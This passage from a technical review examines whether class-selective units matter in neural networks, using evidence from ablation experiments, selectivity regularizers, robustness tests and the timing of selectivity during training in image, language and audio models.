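$$h' = R^{\top} D_i\, R\, h$$

Here h holds the units' activations, R is the rotation, and D_i sets only the i-th coordinate to zero. Rotating and then rotating back changes nothing by itself, so any damage comes from losing the i-th direction. A rotated layer has as many directions as units, and each direction is a random mixture of the units.

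In both AlexNet and a ResNet-18, removing a single unit caused a larger accuracy drop on the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. Taking the maximum drop over classes biases the result upwards for both kinds of removal, so this bias alone cannot explain the difference. It may account for part of it, though, because the bias is larger when a removal changes more answers, and removing units lowered overall accuracy slightly more. Identifying the worst-hit class on half of the validation images and measuring the damage on the other half would make the comparison fairer.

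The control suggests that the unit axes are special compared with typical directions, which fits the hypothesis that nonlinearities acting on each unit separately favour those axes. It doesn't rule out that some other direction, such as a particular mixture of five units, matters more for the bedroom class than the bed unit does, because a random rotation is very unlikely to include such a direction.

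### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad and colleagues addressed the other objection, that the 2018 analysis compared units from different layers. They argue that removing one unit from a large network often has too little effect to be informative, so they ranked units and removed them cumulatively in that order. They ranked the units by mutual information, Kullback–Leibler selectivity, or entropy, which measures how much a unit's output varies. If high-scoring units are important, removing them should do more damage than removing units at random, and removing low-scoring units should do less.

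When units from both hidden layers of the MNIST networks were ranked together, those with the lowest mutual information seemed more important than average. Removing them did slightly more damage than random removal in networks trained with weight decay, and far more in networks trained with dropout. Ranking by entropy gave the same result, but removing units with low Kullback–Leibler selectivity did slightly less damage than random removal.

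Most units in the first hidden layer individually carry little information about the class, because they detect general features that the second layer combines. In the dropout networks, most first-layer units had less mutual information with the class than any second-layer unit. Removing the lowest-ranked units first therefore removed almost all of the first layer before any of the second, leaving the second layer with no useful input.

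Ranking each layer separately reversed the result in networks with ReLU units. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, removing units with high mutual information or Kullback–Leibler selectivity generally did the most damage, and removing those with low values did the least. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of networks trained on FashionMNIST with weight decay, where removing units with low Kullback–Leibler selectivity did more damage than removing units at random.

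Amjad and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Here is an invented network with three units in each of two layers:

| Unit | Layer | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy lost on removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
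| E | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

Within each layer, the more informative units matter more, with a rank correlation of exactly 1. Across all six units, the rank correlation is −0.54. The three least informative units make up the entire first layer. If the losses add up, removing these three units results in a loss of 21 points, compared with 6 for the three most informative. This difference mainly shows that the first layer matters more than the second.

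A layer's depth does not always predict its importance so simply. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* removed groups of similar filters from each convolutional layer of a VGG-19 and found that two fairly deep layers mattered much more than the others. Ranking units across layers can therefore mislead in different ways in different networks, which is another reason to rank them within each layer.

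Simpson's paradox doesn't explain all of the 2018 result, because Morcos and colleagues found no positive relationship in their convolutional networks even when they analyzed the layers separately. Those networks used batch normalization, which may account for the difference. When Amjad and colleagues trained networks with both batch normalization and dropout, the ranking of units made little difference to the damage from removing them, even within a layer. The paradox better explains the weak correlation of 0.095 in the MNIST network, which had no batch normalization and for which Morcos and colleagues gave no figures by layer.

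The relationship was also very weak in networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Even in ReLU networks, part of the relationship comes from separating active units from inactive ones. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing the others had a negligible effect. Any score that gives inactive units a zero would do well in such a layer, even if it ranked the active units badly.

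### What scores for single units miss

Redundancy and synergy can make both single-unit scores and single-unit ablation misleading, sometimes in opposite ways. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of on-off units. In the first pair, the units are duplicates whose output depends only on the class. In the second, their example of synergy, the class depends on whether exactly one unit is on (the exclusive-or function).

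Suppose there are two equally common classes. With the duplicates, the network chooses the second class if at least one unit is on. With the other pair, it chooses the second class if exactly one unit is on. Setting units to zero then gives:

| Pair | Information in each unit | Information in both together | Accuracy without one unit | Accuracy without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
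| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |

Mutual information ranks the duplicate units highest, but the network can lose either one without harm. It gives the exclusive-or units a score of zero, even though removing either one reduces the network's accuracy to chance. Their class selectivity index would also be zero, because their average output is the same for both classes. In networks with many such units, selectivity would correlate negatively with the damage caused by removing a unit, even though the selective units carry plenty of information.

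In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units to destroy classification, but 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy, which is a sign of redundancy. In the first hidden layer, the units' outputs varied but had little mutual information with the class, and removing units in ranked order did barely more damage than removing them at random. They suspect that these units are informative mainly in combination.

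Amjad and colleagues also point out that a selectivity ranking can fail when every unit is informative. If one class is especially easy to recognize, all the units in a layer may have their highest Kullback–Leibler selectivity for that class. Keeping only the top-ranked units could then leave a network that recognizes the easy class and confuses the others.

A very small network has less room for redundancy, so removing single units has clearer effects. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* tested one with 20 units in its first hidden layer, trained on MNIST to 94.6% accuracy. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and the network then misclassified most ones, fours, sevens and nines. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. Four other units had little effect when removed. The unit tied to one class was thus less important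 overall than the one that served several, but it still contributed substantially to accuracy.

Even in this network, removing units one at a time missed some of its dependence on them. Removing units 12 and 19 together made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes that it still recognized when either unit was removed alone. Removing a unit can also improve accuracy on some classes. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points.

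The effects of ablating several neurons can also cancel out. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) reports an example from a RoBERTa language model adapted to detect emotions in text. For one sentence about a horror podcast, ablating neuron 700 in the tenth layer changed the sentiment the model assigned, but ablating it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not. One sentence proves little about the model in general, but it shows that ablating more neurons can do less damage than ablating one of them.

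### Language and audio models

In language models, researchers often look for the units associated with a property by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a layer's activations. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that such probes identify highly selective units as the most important. But testing whether the network relies on those units requires ablation.

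Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, compared rankings of both kinds in translation networks. One ranking used a probe to find neurons associated with parts of speech or with categories of meaning. The other used no linguistic labels. Dalvi and colleagues trained three networks on different data and ranked the neurons of one network by their best match in the others:

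$$\text{score}(j) = \max_{k}\; \rho(j, k)$$

where ρ is the correlation between neuron j and a neuron k in another network. The idea is that networks trained separately will both develop the neurons that translation really needs.

Removing the top 50 neurons in this second ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures agreement with human translations. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points. Removing neurons in order of their association with linguistic properties had an intermediate effect, so those neurons mattered to translation, but less than the ones that recurred across networks.

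Information was more concentrated for some properties than for others. A couple of neurons were enough to represent the months of the year, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each involved several dozen. A single measure of how selective a network's units are would miss this variation.

In the same experiments, a probe for English parts of speech reached 93.5% accuracy using all the neurons in the translation network. When Dalvi and colleagues set all but the top-ranked 10% to zero, accuracy fell to 69.8%. When they kept only the bottom 10%, it fell to 15.8%. Training a new probe on each subset alone raised accuracy to 89.1% for the top neurons and 80.6% for the bottom ones. The original probe relied heavily on the top neurons, but much of the information was also available from lower-ranked neurons.

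This distinction matters for the best-known selective unit in a language model, the "sentiment neuron". Alec Radford and co-workers had found it in 2017 in a network trained to predict the text of Amazon reviews, and reported that this one neuron was a strong predictor of whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained classifiers on the network's activations with and without it:

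| Neurons used | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Short film reviews | Product reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron made little difference to accuracy, which rose slightly on the first dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random set of 100 neurons, and most did better than a classifier that used the sentiment neuron alone.

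Donnelly and Roegiest see their result as agreeing with that of Morcos and colleagues (2018), but they trained a new classifier after each removal. Their experiment therefore shows that other neurons also carry information about sentiment, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained with the sentiment neuron can do without it. Networks can recover from severe damage when retrained. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, a VGG-19 that had lost a quarter of the filters in one of its two most important layers came within 1 point of its original top-5 accuracy after one more epoch of training.

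Later work studied directions rather than single neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that, across a range of models, one direction in activation space captures most of the information about sentiment, and interventions confirmed that the models use it. A small number of neurons and attention heads also played a notable role. A model can therefore rely on one direction for sentiment even if no single neuron is indispensable.

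A few neurons can still dominate a particular property. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranked neurons by their importance for expressing an emotion and silenced the top ones in every layer of a language model. It then measured how strongly the model's activations pointed along the direction for that emotion. This score fell sharply with two or four neurons silenced per layer, then changed little with up to 128. The experiment measured the effect on the emotion, not on the model's general performance, much as Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on bedrooms, not on all 365 places.

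The most recent test comes from sound. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied a 12-layer transformer that had learned from audio recordings without labels and has 36,864 neurons of the kind they examined. They scored each neuron by how evenly its activity was spread over the classes:

$$-\sum_{c} \tilde{P}_c \log \tilde{P}_c$$

Here P̃_c is class c's share of the neuron's activity, calculated from how often the neuron is active for each class. A low score means that the neuron responds to few classes. Unlike the class selectivity index, the score ignores how strongly the neuron responds.

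Kawamura and colleagues silenced 22 neurons, 0.06% of the total, that were specific to both anger and happiness in recordings of acted speech. Accuracy fell for those two emotions and changed little for the others. Silencing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

The results for music were less clear. Silencing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved the recognition of country and pop, while silencing random neurons had no effect. The network had classified classical and jazz with 100% accuracy before the silencing, so its margin on those genres may have hidden some of the damage. The improvement for other genres resembles what Kanda and colleagues found in image networks, where some selective units helped the network recognize their own category but interfered with its recognition of others.

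## Training networks to have less or more class selectivity

Ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn selectivity, because it starts from a trained network whose units have already adjusted to one another. A network trained without selective units might have performed just as well. Batch normalization and dropout change selectivity during training, but they also change learning speed, noise and redundancy. Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity more directly by adding the class selectivity index to the training loss.

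### The selectivity regularizer

The index can go into the training loss because it is differentiable, which means that gradient descent can work out how a small change in each weight would change it. The loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \; - \; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In it, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c. The second term is the selectivity regularizer. It contains the mean selectivity of the network's units,

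$$\mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u\right)$$

where SI_u is the class selectivity index of unit u, U_l is the number of units in layer l, and L is the number of layers. The mean is taken within each layer first and then across layers, so that wide late layers don't dominate. If a layer of 64 units averages 0.1 and a layer of 512 units averages 0.4, this gives 0.25, whereas pooling all 576 units would give 0.37.

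The regularizer penalizes selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. At α = −1, lowering the mean index by 0.1 reduces the loss as much as raising the probability of the correct class by about a tenth of its value. The regularizer applies to every hidden layer with a nonlinearity but not to the output layer, whose units must be class-selective for the network to classify anything.

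Leavitt and Morcos computed the class selectivity index on each mini-batch during training and on the whole test set for the results they reported. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random seeds, or five for ResNet-50.

### Lowering selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos set out three possible outcomes. If selectivity harms generalization, as the negative correlations from ablation suggested, lowering it should raise test accuracy. If selectivity is necessary for representing classes well, lowering it should reduce accuracy. If it is a by-product of training, accuracy should stay the same.

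ResNet-18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 500 training images of 64 × 64 pixels per class, showed the clearest improvement. Their accuracy rose from 51.57% without the regularizer to 53.60% at α = −1, while the mean selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Every tested value from −0.1 to −2.5 gave a significant gain. At α = −3, accuracy matched that of the unregularized networks, with a third of their selectivity. Accuracy fell increasingly below that level only beyond about α = −3.5, where the mean index was 0.10. ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images gained about 1 point.

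On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity brought no gain but cost little:

| Network | Mean index without regularizer | Reduction in the index | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 3-fold | none detectable |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 2.5-fold | none detectable |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 20-fold | −2 points |
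| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 10-fold | −1 point |

In ResNet-20, the loss of accuracy first became statistically significant at α = −1, where the mean selectivity index had dropped from 0.22 to 0.07. In VGG-16, the loss was statistically significant even at α = −0.1, though very small.

The effect also depended on layer depth. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity only in the first three layers, accuracy still improved in ResNet-18 and hardly changed in ResNet-20. Penalizing only the last three layers lowered accuracy in ResNet-20. It raised accuracy in ResNet-18 by less than half a point, and that gain had disappeared by α = −0.4. This fits the ablation results, in which class-selective units seemed to matter least in early layers.

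### Raising selectivity

Rewarding class selectivity (positive α) lowered accuracy in every network and at every strength tested. The decline was significant even at α = 0.1, the smallest positive value, and at α = 5 the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell to about 25%. ResNet-20 declined even faster. At a strength of 2, ResNet-18 networks penalized for selectivity were 6 percentage points more accurate than those rewarded for it.

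Leavitt and Morcos checked whether something other than selectivity could explain the damage:

- **Dead units.** In ResNet-20, rewarding selectivity killed many units, which reduces the network's capacity. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, a variant that lets a fraction of negative inputs through, eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. ResNet-18 had almost no dead units to begin with.
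- **Units that rarely fire.** A unit can reach an index of 1 by responding weakly to a few images of one class and to nothing else. Yet at α = 0.7 most units still responded to over 80% of images, and ResNet-20 had already lost 5 points.
- **Units stuck with one class.** A reward for selectivity might lock each unit into whichever class it happened to prefer first. However, nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once, and phasing the reward in gradually had similar effects.

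Narrow layers can explain at most part of the harm from rewarding selectivity. The first layers of a ResNet-18 have 64 feature maps each. If each map responded to only one class, at least 136 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet would activate no map in that layer. But rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers also lowered accuracy immediately, and those layers are much wider and closer to the output.

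In ResNet-18, rewarding selectivity raised the average mutual information between a unit's activity and the class, but the network classified less accurately. The information in different units may have overlapped more, so that together they distinguished fewer classes. In ResNet-20, the relationship between mutual information and the selectivity index was less consistent at large positive values of α. Leavitt and Morcos were reluctant to draw strong conclusions about mutual information, because it is a very different quantity from class selectivity and because the 2018 ablation study had found no clear relationship between mutual information, class selectivity and a unit's importance.

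### Selectivity hidden in combinations of units

A network could satisfy the selectivity penalty without losing any class information. Suppose unit A averages 11 for cats and 10 for every other class, while unit B averages 10 for all classes. Their selectivity indices are 1/21 ≈ 0.05 and 0. But the next layer can subtract B from A, which amounts to reading the activations along the direction (1, −1)/√2. The difference averages 1 for cats and 0 for every other class, so its index is 1.

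Leavitt and Morcos first looked for this kind of remixing with the canonical correlation distance, which is near zero when two layers contain the same information but mix it differently across their units. Adding a constant to a unit's activations doesn't change the distance. For each value of α, they measured the distance between all 190 pairs of the 20 regularized networks, and between all 400 pairs of one regularized and one unregularized network. If the penalty only remixed the units, the two sets of distances should be similar.

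The distances to unregularized networks were significantly larger than the baseline at every strength in ResNet-20 and at every strength except α = −0.1 in ResNet-18, and they grew as the penalty got stronger. So the regularized layers differed by more than a remixing. This doesn't establish that the difference was a loss of selectivity, since a penalty can change a layer in other ways. The baseline also covers only the variation among regularized networks. If unregularized networks vary more among themselves, that would account for some of the extra distance.

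The second check measured off-axis selectivity itself. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for a set of directions W that makes the mean index as high as possible:

$$\max_{W}\; SI(A\,W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^{\top}W = I$$

Here A contains the layer's activations, with one row per image. The constraint keeps the directions perpendicular and of length 1. Without it, the best solution would be to repeat the single most selective direction. They found W on validation images and computed the index on test images. In the example with units A and B, such a search could recover the hidden cat detector.

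In both ResNets, the selectivity of these optimized directions fell as the penalty got stronger, though it remained above that of the units, as expected of a maximum. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that the regularizer reduces selectivity overall and doesn't just rotate it away from the unit axes.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the optimized directions were about equally selective whatever the value of α. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the regularizer has less effect there because these layers are close to the output. The last layer also has to keep some selective directions for the network to classify accurately. A ResNet computes each class's output score as a weighted sum of the final feature maps, averaged over their grids. Each set of weights defines a direction in the last layer, and an accurate network needs the score along that direction to be higher for its own class.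 Training can make individual units less selective without removing these directions.

The search may miss some selectivity in earlier layers because it allows only as many directions as there are units, all perpendicular to one another. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a review comparing methods from neuroscience and interpretability research, describes superposition, in which a layer's features overlap, as the emerging view. If that view is right, no perpendicular set of directions can match all the features. The score is also a mean over every direction in the layer, so a few highly selective ones could go unnoticed.

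The index also requires nonnegative activations, so Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the minimum value along each direction, which can lower the index. If a direction averages 1 for cats and 0 for other classes but reaches −2 on one unusual image, the shifted averages are 3 and 2, and the index drops from 1 to 0.2. The result is therefore an estimate, and the true maximum could be higher. Both checks support the claim that the penalty reduced selectivity beyond the unit axes, but neither measures how much remained.

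### Corrupted and adversarial images

Leavitt and Morcos later studied altered images in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020). They distinguish average-case changes, such as noise and blur, from worst-case changes, which an attacker designs to cause an error. Lowering class selectivity made networks more robust to average-case changes but less robust to worst-case ones.

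On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, mean accuracy rose from about 13.5% without the regularizer to about 17% at α = −2. Some of this gain was likely because the regularized networks were also more accurate on clean images, but only by about 2 points at most. Based on the clean accuracies from the first study, an unregularized network keeps about 26% of its accuracy under corruption (13.5/51.57), and the regularized one keeps at least about 32% (17/53.60). An earlier version of the work, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones and still found an advantage for low selectivity.

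For worst-case changes, the study used two standard attacks that have full access to the network. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}\big)$$

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Networks with low selectivity were more vulnerable to both attacks, and networks with high selectivity were more robust.

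The relationship also held in reverse, with training for robustness changing class selectivity. Selectivity fell when networks were trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each image to prepare a network for corruptions, and rose when they were trained on adversarial images. However, selectivity had no effect on performance on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers often misclassify them.

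The study's explanation rests on two measurements. One is dimensionality, the number of directions along which a layer's activations vary appreciably. In early layers, networks with lower selectivity had higher dimensionality, and adversarial images increased dimensionality more than corrupted images did. The other is the gradient of each unit's activation with respect to the input, which measures the unit's sensitivity to small changes in the pixels. This gradient varied more from unit to unit and from image to image in highly selective networks. In networks with low selectivity, units contribute more evenly to processing each image, which gives an attacker more units to exploit.

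A hypothetical example shows why evenness across units could matter more for attacks than for random corruption. Suppose a small change to the image can shift unit i's contribution by up to s_i. Under random corruption, the shifts have random signs, so their total has a standard deviation of √(Σs_i²). An ideal attack makes every shift count against the correct answer, for a total of Σs_i.

| Sensitivity of the units | Typical random shift | Worst-case shift |
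|---|---|---|
| 100 units with s = 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 units with s = 5, the rest 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two networks are equally vulnerable to random corruption, but an attack does five times as much damage to the network whose units are evenly sensitive.

This explanation accounts for the vulnerability to attacks but not for the better results on corrupted images. The evidence for it is also correlational, since changing α alters selectivity, dimensionality and gradients together. Alternatively, the attacks may have worked less well on selective networks because both attacks follow the gradient, and units that are silent for most images provide no gradient on those images. A network can then resist these attacks while remaining vulnerable to others, a problem known as gradient masking. Testing with attacks that don't use gradients would help rule this out.

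### Neither necessary nor sufficient?

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for convolutional networks to classify images, and that it can even be harmful. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical review, accepts that selectivity isn't necessary for better performance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) uses their experiments to warn against explaining a network through properties of single neurons just because those properties are easy to grasp.

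The claim that class selectivity isn't sufficient for accuracy is the easier of the two to accept. Networks with very selective units classified badly, and few people would have expected selectivity alone to make a network accurate.

The evidence on whether networks need class selectivity is good for CIFAR-10, with some reservations about the size of the effects. ResNet-20 was right on roughly 90% of images, so losing 2 percentage points of accuracy increased its errors by about a fifth. A low mean could also hide a few selective units. A 20-fold reduction leaves a mean index of about 0.011, which is what a layer of 64 feature maps would have if one map had an index of 0.7 and the rest had 0. A layer with that mean could not have one such map for each class.

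A more basic limitation is that the index compares only class averages. Adding a constant to a unit's activations lowers its index without removing any information, as in the example of units A and B. If unit A's responses vary by only 0.1 around 11 for cats and around 10 for the other classes, the unit separates cats from everything else almost perfectly, even though its index is 0.05.

Leavitt and Morcos addressed much of this objection by using other measures. One is precision, the share of a unit's most strongly activating images that belongs to the most common class among them. The number of images used equals the number of test images per class. Precision depends only on the order of the images by activation, so adding a constant to the unit's activations doesn't change it. Both precision and mutual information fell under the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks to have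 a low d′, which compares the distance between class averages with the spread of responses around them, and got broadly similar results. The regularizer therefore made units less informative about the class, rather than only lowering their measured selectivity.

None of these measures covers information that exists only in the joint activity of several units, as in the exclusive-or example. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that unselective units contribute this kind of information. Correlations between units can help to separate classes even when no unit's average response does. If they are right, their networks still represent classes very well, but in the joint activity of units rather than in individual units.

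Exempting the output layer similarly limits the claim. Every network in these experiments ended in class-selective units, and the last hidden layers kept class-selective directions. The experiments show that class selectivity can be delayed until near the end of a network.

### The source of the gain on Tiny ImageNet

The claim that selectivity can be harmful rests mainly on the gain of about 2 points in ResNet-18. That gain could come from regularization in general rather than from lower selectivity. Almost any penalty that makes memorizing the training set harder can improve test accuracy when data are scarce, and Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many, and networks trained on it showed no gain. Comparing the selectivity penalty with an equally well-tuned penalty that ignores class labels would separate the two explanations.

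The way the index is computed during training makes this explanation more plausible. A mini-batch of 4,096 images, the size used for ResNet-18, contains about 20 images from each of 200 classes. If a unit's responses are unrelated to class and their standard deviation across images equals their mean, the highest of its 200 class averages will be about 60% above the mean by chance alone, which gives an index of about 0.24. The network can lower that index only by making the unit's responses vary less overall. Part of the penalty therefore acts on variation whether or not it is related to class.

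The same bias affects the published figures. With 50 test images per class, this unselective unit would score about 0.16, so the drop from 0.35 to 0.22 in ResNet-18 is hard to interpret as a loss of selectivity alone. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, it would score only about 0.02, so the near-zero values for ResNet-20 should be roughly accurate.

### The regularizer on ImageNet

The main later use of the regularizer didn't reproduce the gain. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) applied it to all but the last of the four groups of layers in ResNet-50 networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset. At α = −1, the strength that had worked best on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was about the same as without the regularizer. Much stronger penalties seriously harmed accuracy only when they were active from the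 very start of training. Rewarding selectivity during the first few epochs didn't improve accuracy either.

Leaving out the last group of layers probably doesn't explain the missing gain, because Leavitt and Morcos got an improvement from the first three layers alone. The larger amount of data is a more plausible explanation, since ImageNet has more than twice as many training images per class, which would leave less for a general regularizer to improve. The result agrees with Leavitt and Morcos that networks can work with less selectivity, but it weakens the case that ordinary levels are harmful.

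Mini-batch size may also have affected the results. Ranadive and colleagues trained with batches of 256 images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so most classes are missing from each batch and most of those present appear only once. If they computed the penalty batch by batch, as Leavitt and Morcos did, the penalty compared individual images more than classes.

The ablation experiments left open whether batch normalization makes networks less reliant on single directions partly by lowering selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues proposed. Researchers could also use the regularizer to test this, since it changes selectivity without adding or removing normalization. They would train networks at several values of α and measure the ablation area of each.

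### Suppressing specialized neurons in other kinds of model

All the experiments with the regularizer used image classifiers. Language models have no small set of classes from which to compute the index, so related work instead classifies neurons as monosemantic if they respond to a single feature, such as French text, or polysemantic if they respond to several. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) found that deactivating a monosemantic neuron for French raised the loss more in a smaller model than in a larger one. It hypothesized that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. The study then developed a method to detect and suppress these neurons during training, and tested it on language, images and physics simulation.

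*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) applied the idea to Pythia, a family of language models of increasing size. Monosemanticity fell as the models got larger, and the middle layers were the least monosemantic. Suppressing monosemantic neurons in the middle layers gave the best scores in almost all cases. In the 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, suppressing them in just layers 11 and 12 worked about as well as in the whole middle third, and better than in the first and last layers. In image classifiers, by contrast, much of the benefit had come from the first three layers.

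These results don't show that specialization makes models perform worse. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides how specialized their neurons are, and a method that disturbs certain neurons during training may, like dropout, help for reasons other than reducing specialization.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting a small network's neurons with more negative biases made more of them monosemantic, usually without significantly reducing performance. Only the models with 256, 384 and 512 neurons did slightly worse. By contrast, when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded class selectivity, even the weakest reward measurably reduced performance.

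Class selectivity and monosemanticity are different properties, which may explain the contrast. An edge detector is monosemantic because it responds to one feature, but its class selectivity is low. Rewarding class selectivity therefore discourages such units, while encouraging monosemanticity can preserve them. The methods also differed. A negative initial bias sets only the starting point, so training can undo it wherever a neuron that responds to several features would work better, while a reward in the loss applies throughout training.

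## When during training class selectivity matters

A trained network can do without many of its class-selective units, and a moderate penalty on selectivity during training does little or no harm. To find out why networks learn selectivity at all, Ranadive and colleagues studied the first epochs of training. They found that a strong penalty does lasting damage if it is active from the start, but hardly any if it begins one epoch later. They conclude that networks need class-selective units early in training, and that those in the early layers of a finished network are mostly left over from that time. Their evidence that timing matters is good, but it is less clear that selectivity is what the network needs at that stage.

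### The rise and fall of selectivity

Ranadive and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs and computed the class selectivity index on the 50,000 validation images after every epoch. Most of a ResNet-50's layers belong to four consecutive groups. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. Over the next two or three epochs, it fell partway back in the first three groups but stayed high in the fourth. The index settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two groups, 0.4 in the third and 0.7 in the fourth.

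To time the rise more exactly, Ranadive and colleagues also saved a network every 1,000 mini-batches, or ten times per epoch. Selectivity had already risen in every group after 2,000 mini-batches, a fifth of the way through the first epoch. In the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the index settled at about the same values, but only the third and fourth groups showed the early rise. They suggest that these networks have too few layers, or too few feature maps per layer, for a stronger effect.

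The settled values in the first two groups are not far above chance. With 1,000 classes and 50 validation images per class, a unit that responds independently of class would still have a selectivity index of about 0.19 if the standard deviation of its responses equals their mean, and about 0.10 if it is half the mean. Some of the apparent remaining selectivity may be noise. The early peak could also be inflated if unit responses in a barely trained network vary more relative to their mean. Recomputing the index at each epoch with shuffled validation labels would give a baseline to subtract.

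### Removing selective units at different epochs

Ranadive and colleagues then removed units from networks saved at different epochs, starting with the most selective, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing units in random order. In the first three groups, removing selective units reduced accuracy more in the early epochs than later. The loss from random removal hardly changed over training, so the early networks weren't more fragile in general.

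Yet in the fully trained networks, removing random units from these three groups did more damage than removing selective ones, so the selective units mattered less than typical ones. In the fourth group, selective units stayed important throughout training and mattered more than typical ones in the finished networks. This makes sense because the group is so close to the output.

The top-ranked units also change during training. At the peak, they have higher selectivity indices than the top-ranked units of a later epoch, so removing the same number takes away more selectivity. Choosing a set of units at the peak and removing the same set at later epochs would show whether those units lose their importance or other units replace them in the ranking.

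### Penalizing selectivity from different starting points

To test for a causal effect, Ranadive and colleagues used Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity regularizer, which penalizes selectivity more strongly as α becomes more negative. They applied it only to the first three groups and varied its strength and the epoch at which it began, where epoch 0 is the untrained network.

| When the penalty was active | α | Result |
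|---|---|---|
| From epoch 0 or from epoch 5 | −1 | Little difference from unpenalized networks |
| From epoch 0 | −5 | Less accurate than with a start at epoch 5 |
| From epoch 0 | −10 or −20 | Much less accurate than with a start at epoch 5 |
| From epoch 5 | −20 | Almost as accurate as unpenalized networks |
| From epoch 0, training extended to 60 epochs | −20 | Never caught up |
| First four epochs only | −20 | Caught up by about epoch 20 |

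Starting the penalty at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 did no more harm than starting it at epoch 5, so only the first epoch made a difference. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also did worse when the penalty began at epoch 0 than at epoch 5.

Ranadive and colleagues call the first epochs a critical period, a term that in neuroscience usually refers to a stage of development when deprivation leaves permanent deficits. The last row of the table doesn't fit that description, because networks trained under the penalty for their first four epochs recovered once it was removed. The damage lasted only when the penalty stayed on. A network seems to need some period of training without a strong penalty, but that period doesn't have to be the first epoch. A late rise in selectivity in the recovering networks would support the idea that they needed it. If they recovered without one, they probably needed something else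 that the penalty had blocked.

Increasing selectivity in the early epochs didn't help either. With α at +10 or +20 in the first three groups for four epochs, the index rose to nearly 1 and accuracy was much worse. Rewards of +1 and +5 in all four groups also lowered accuracy, even when they lasted only one epoch. Ranadive and colleagues infer that a network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself. The penalty at α = −1 did no harm, which suggests that a network can be somewhat less selective without losing accuracy.

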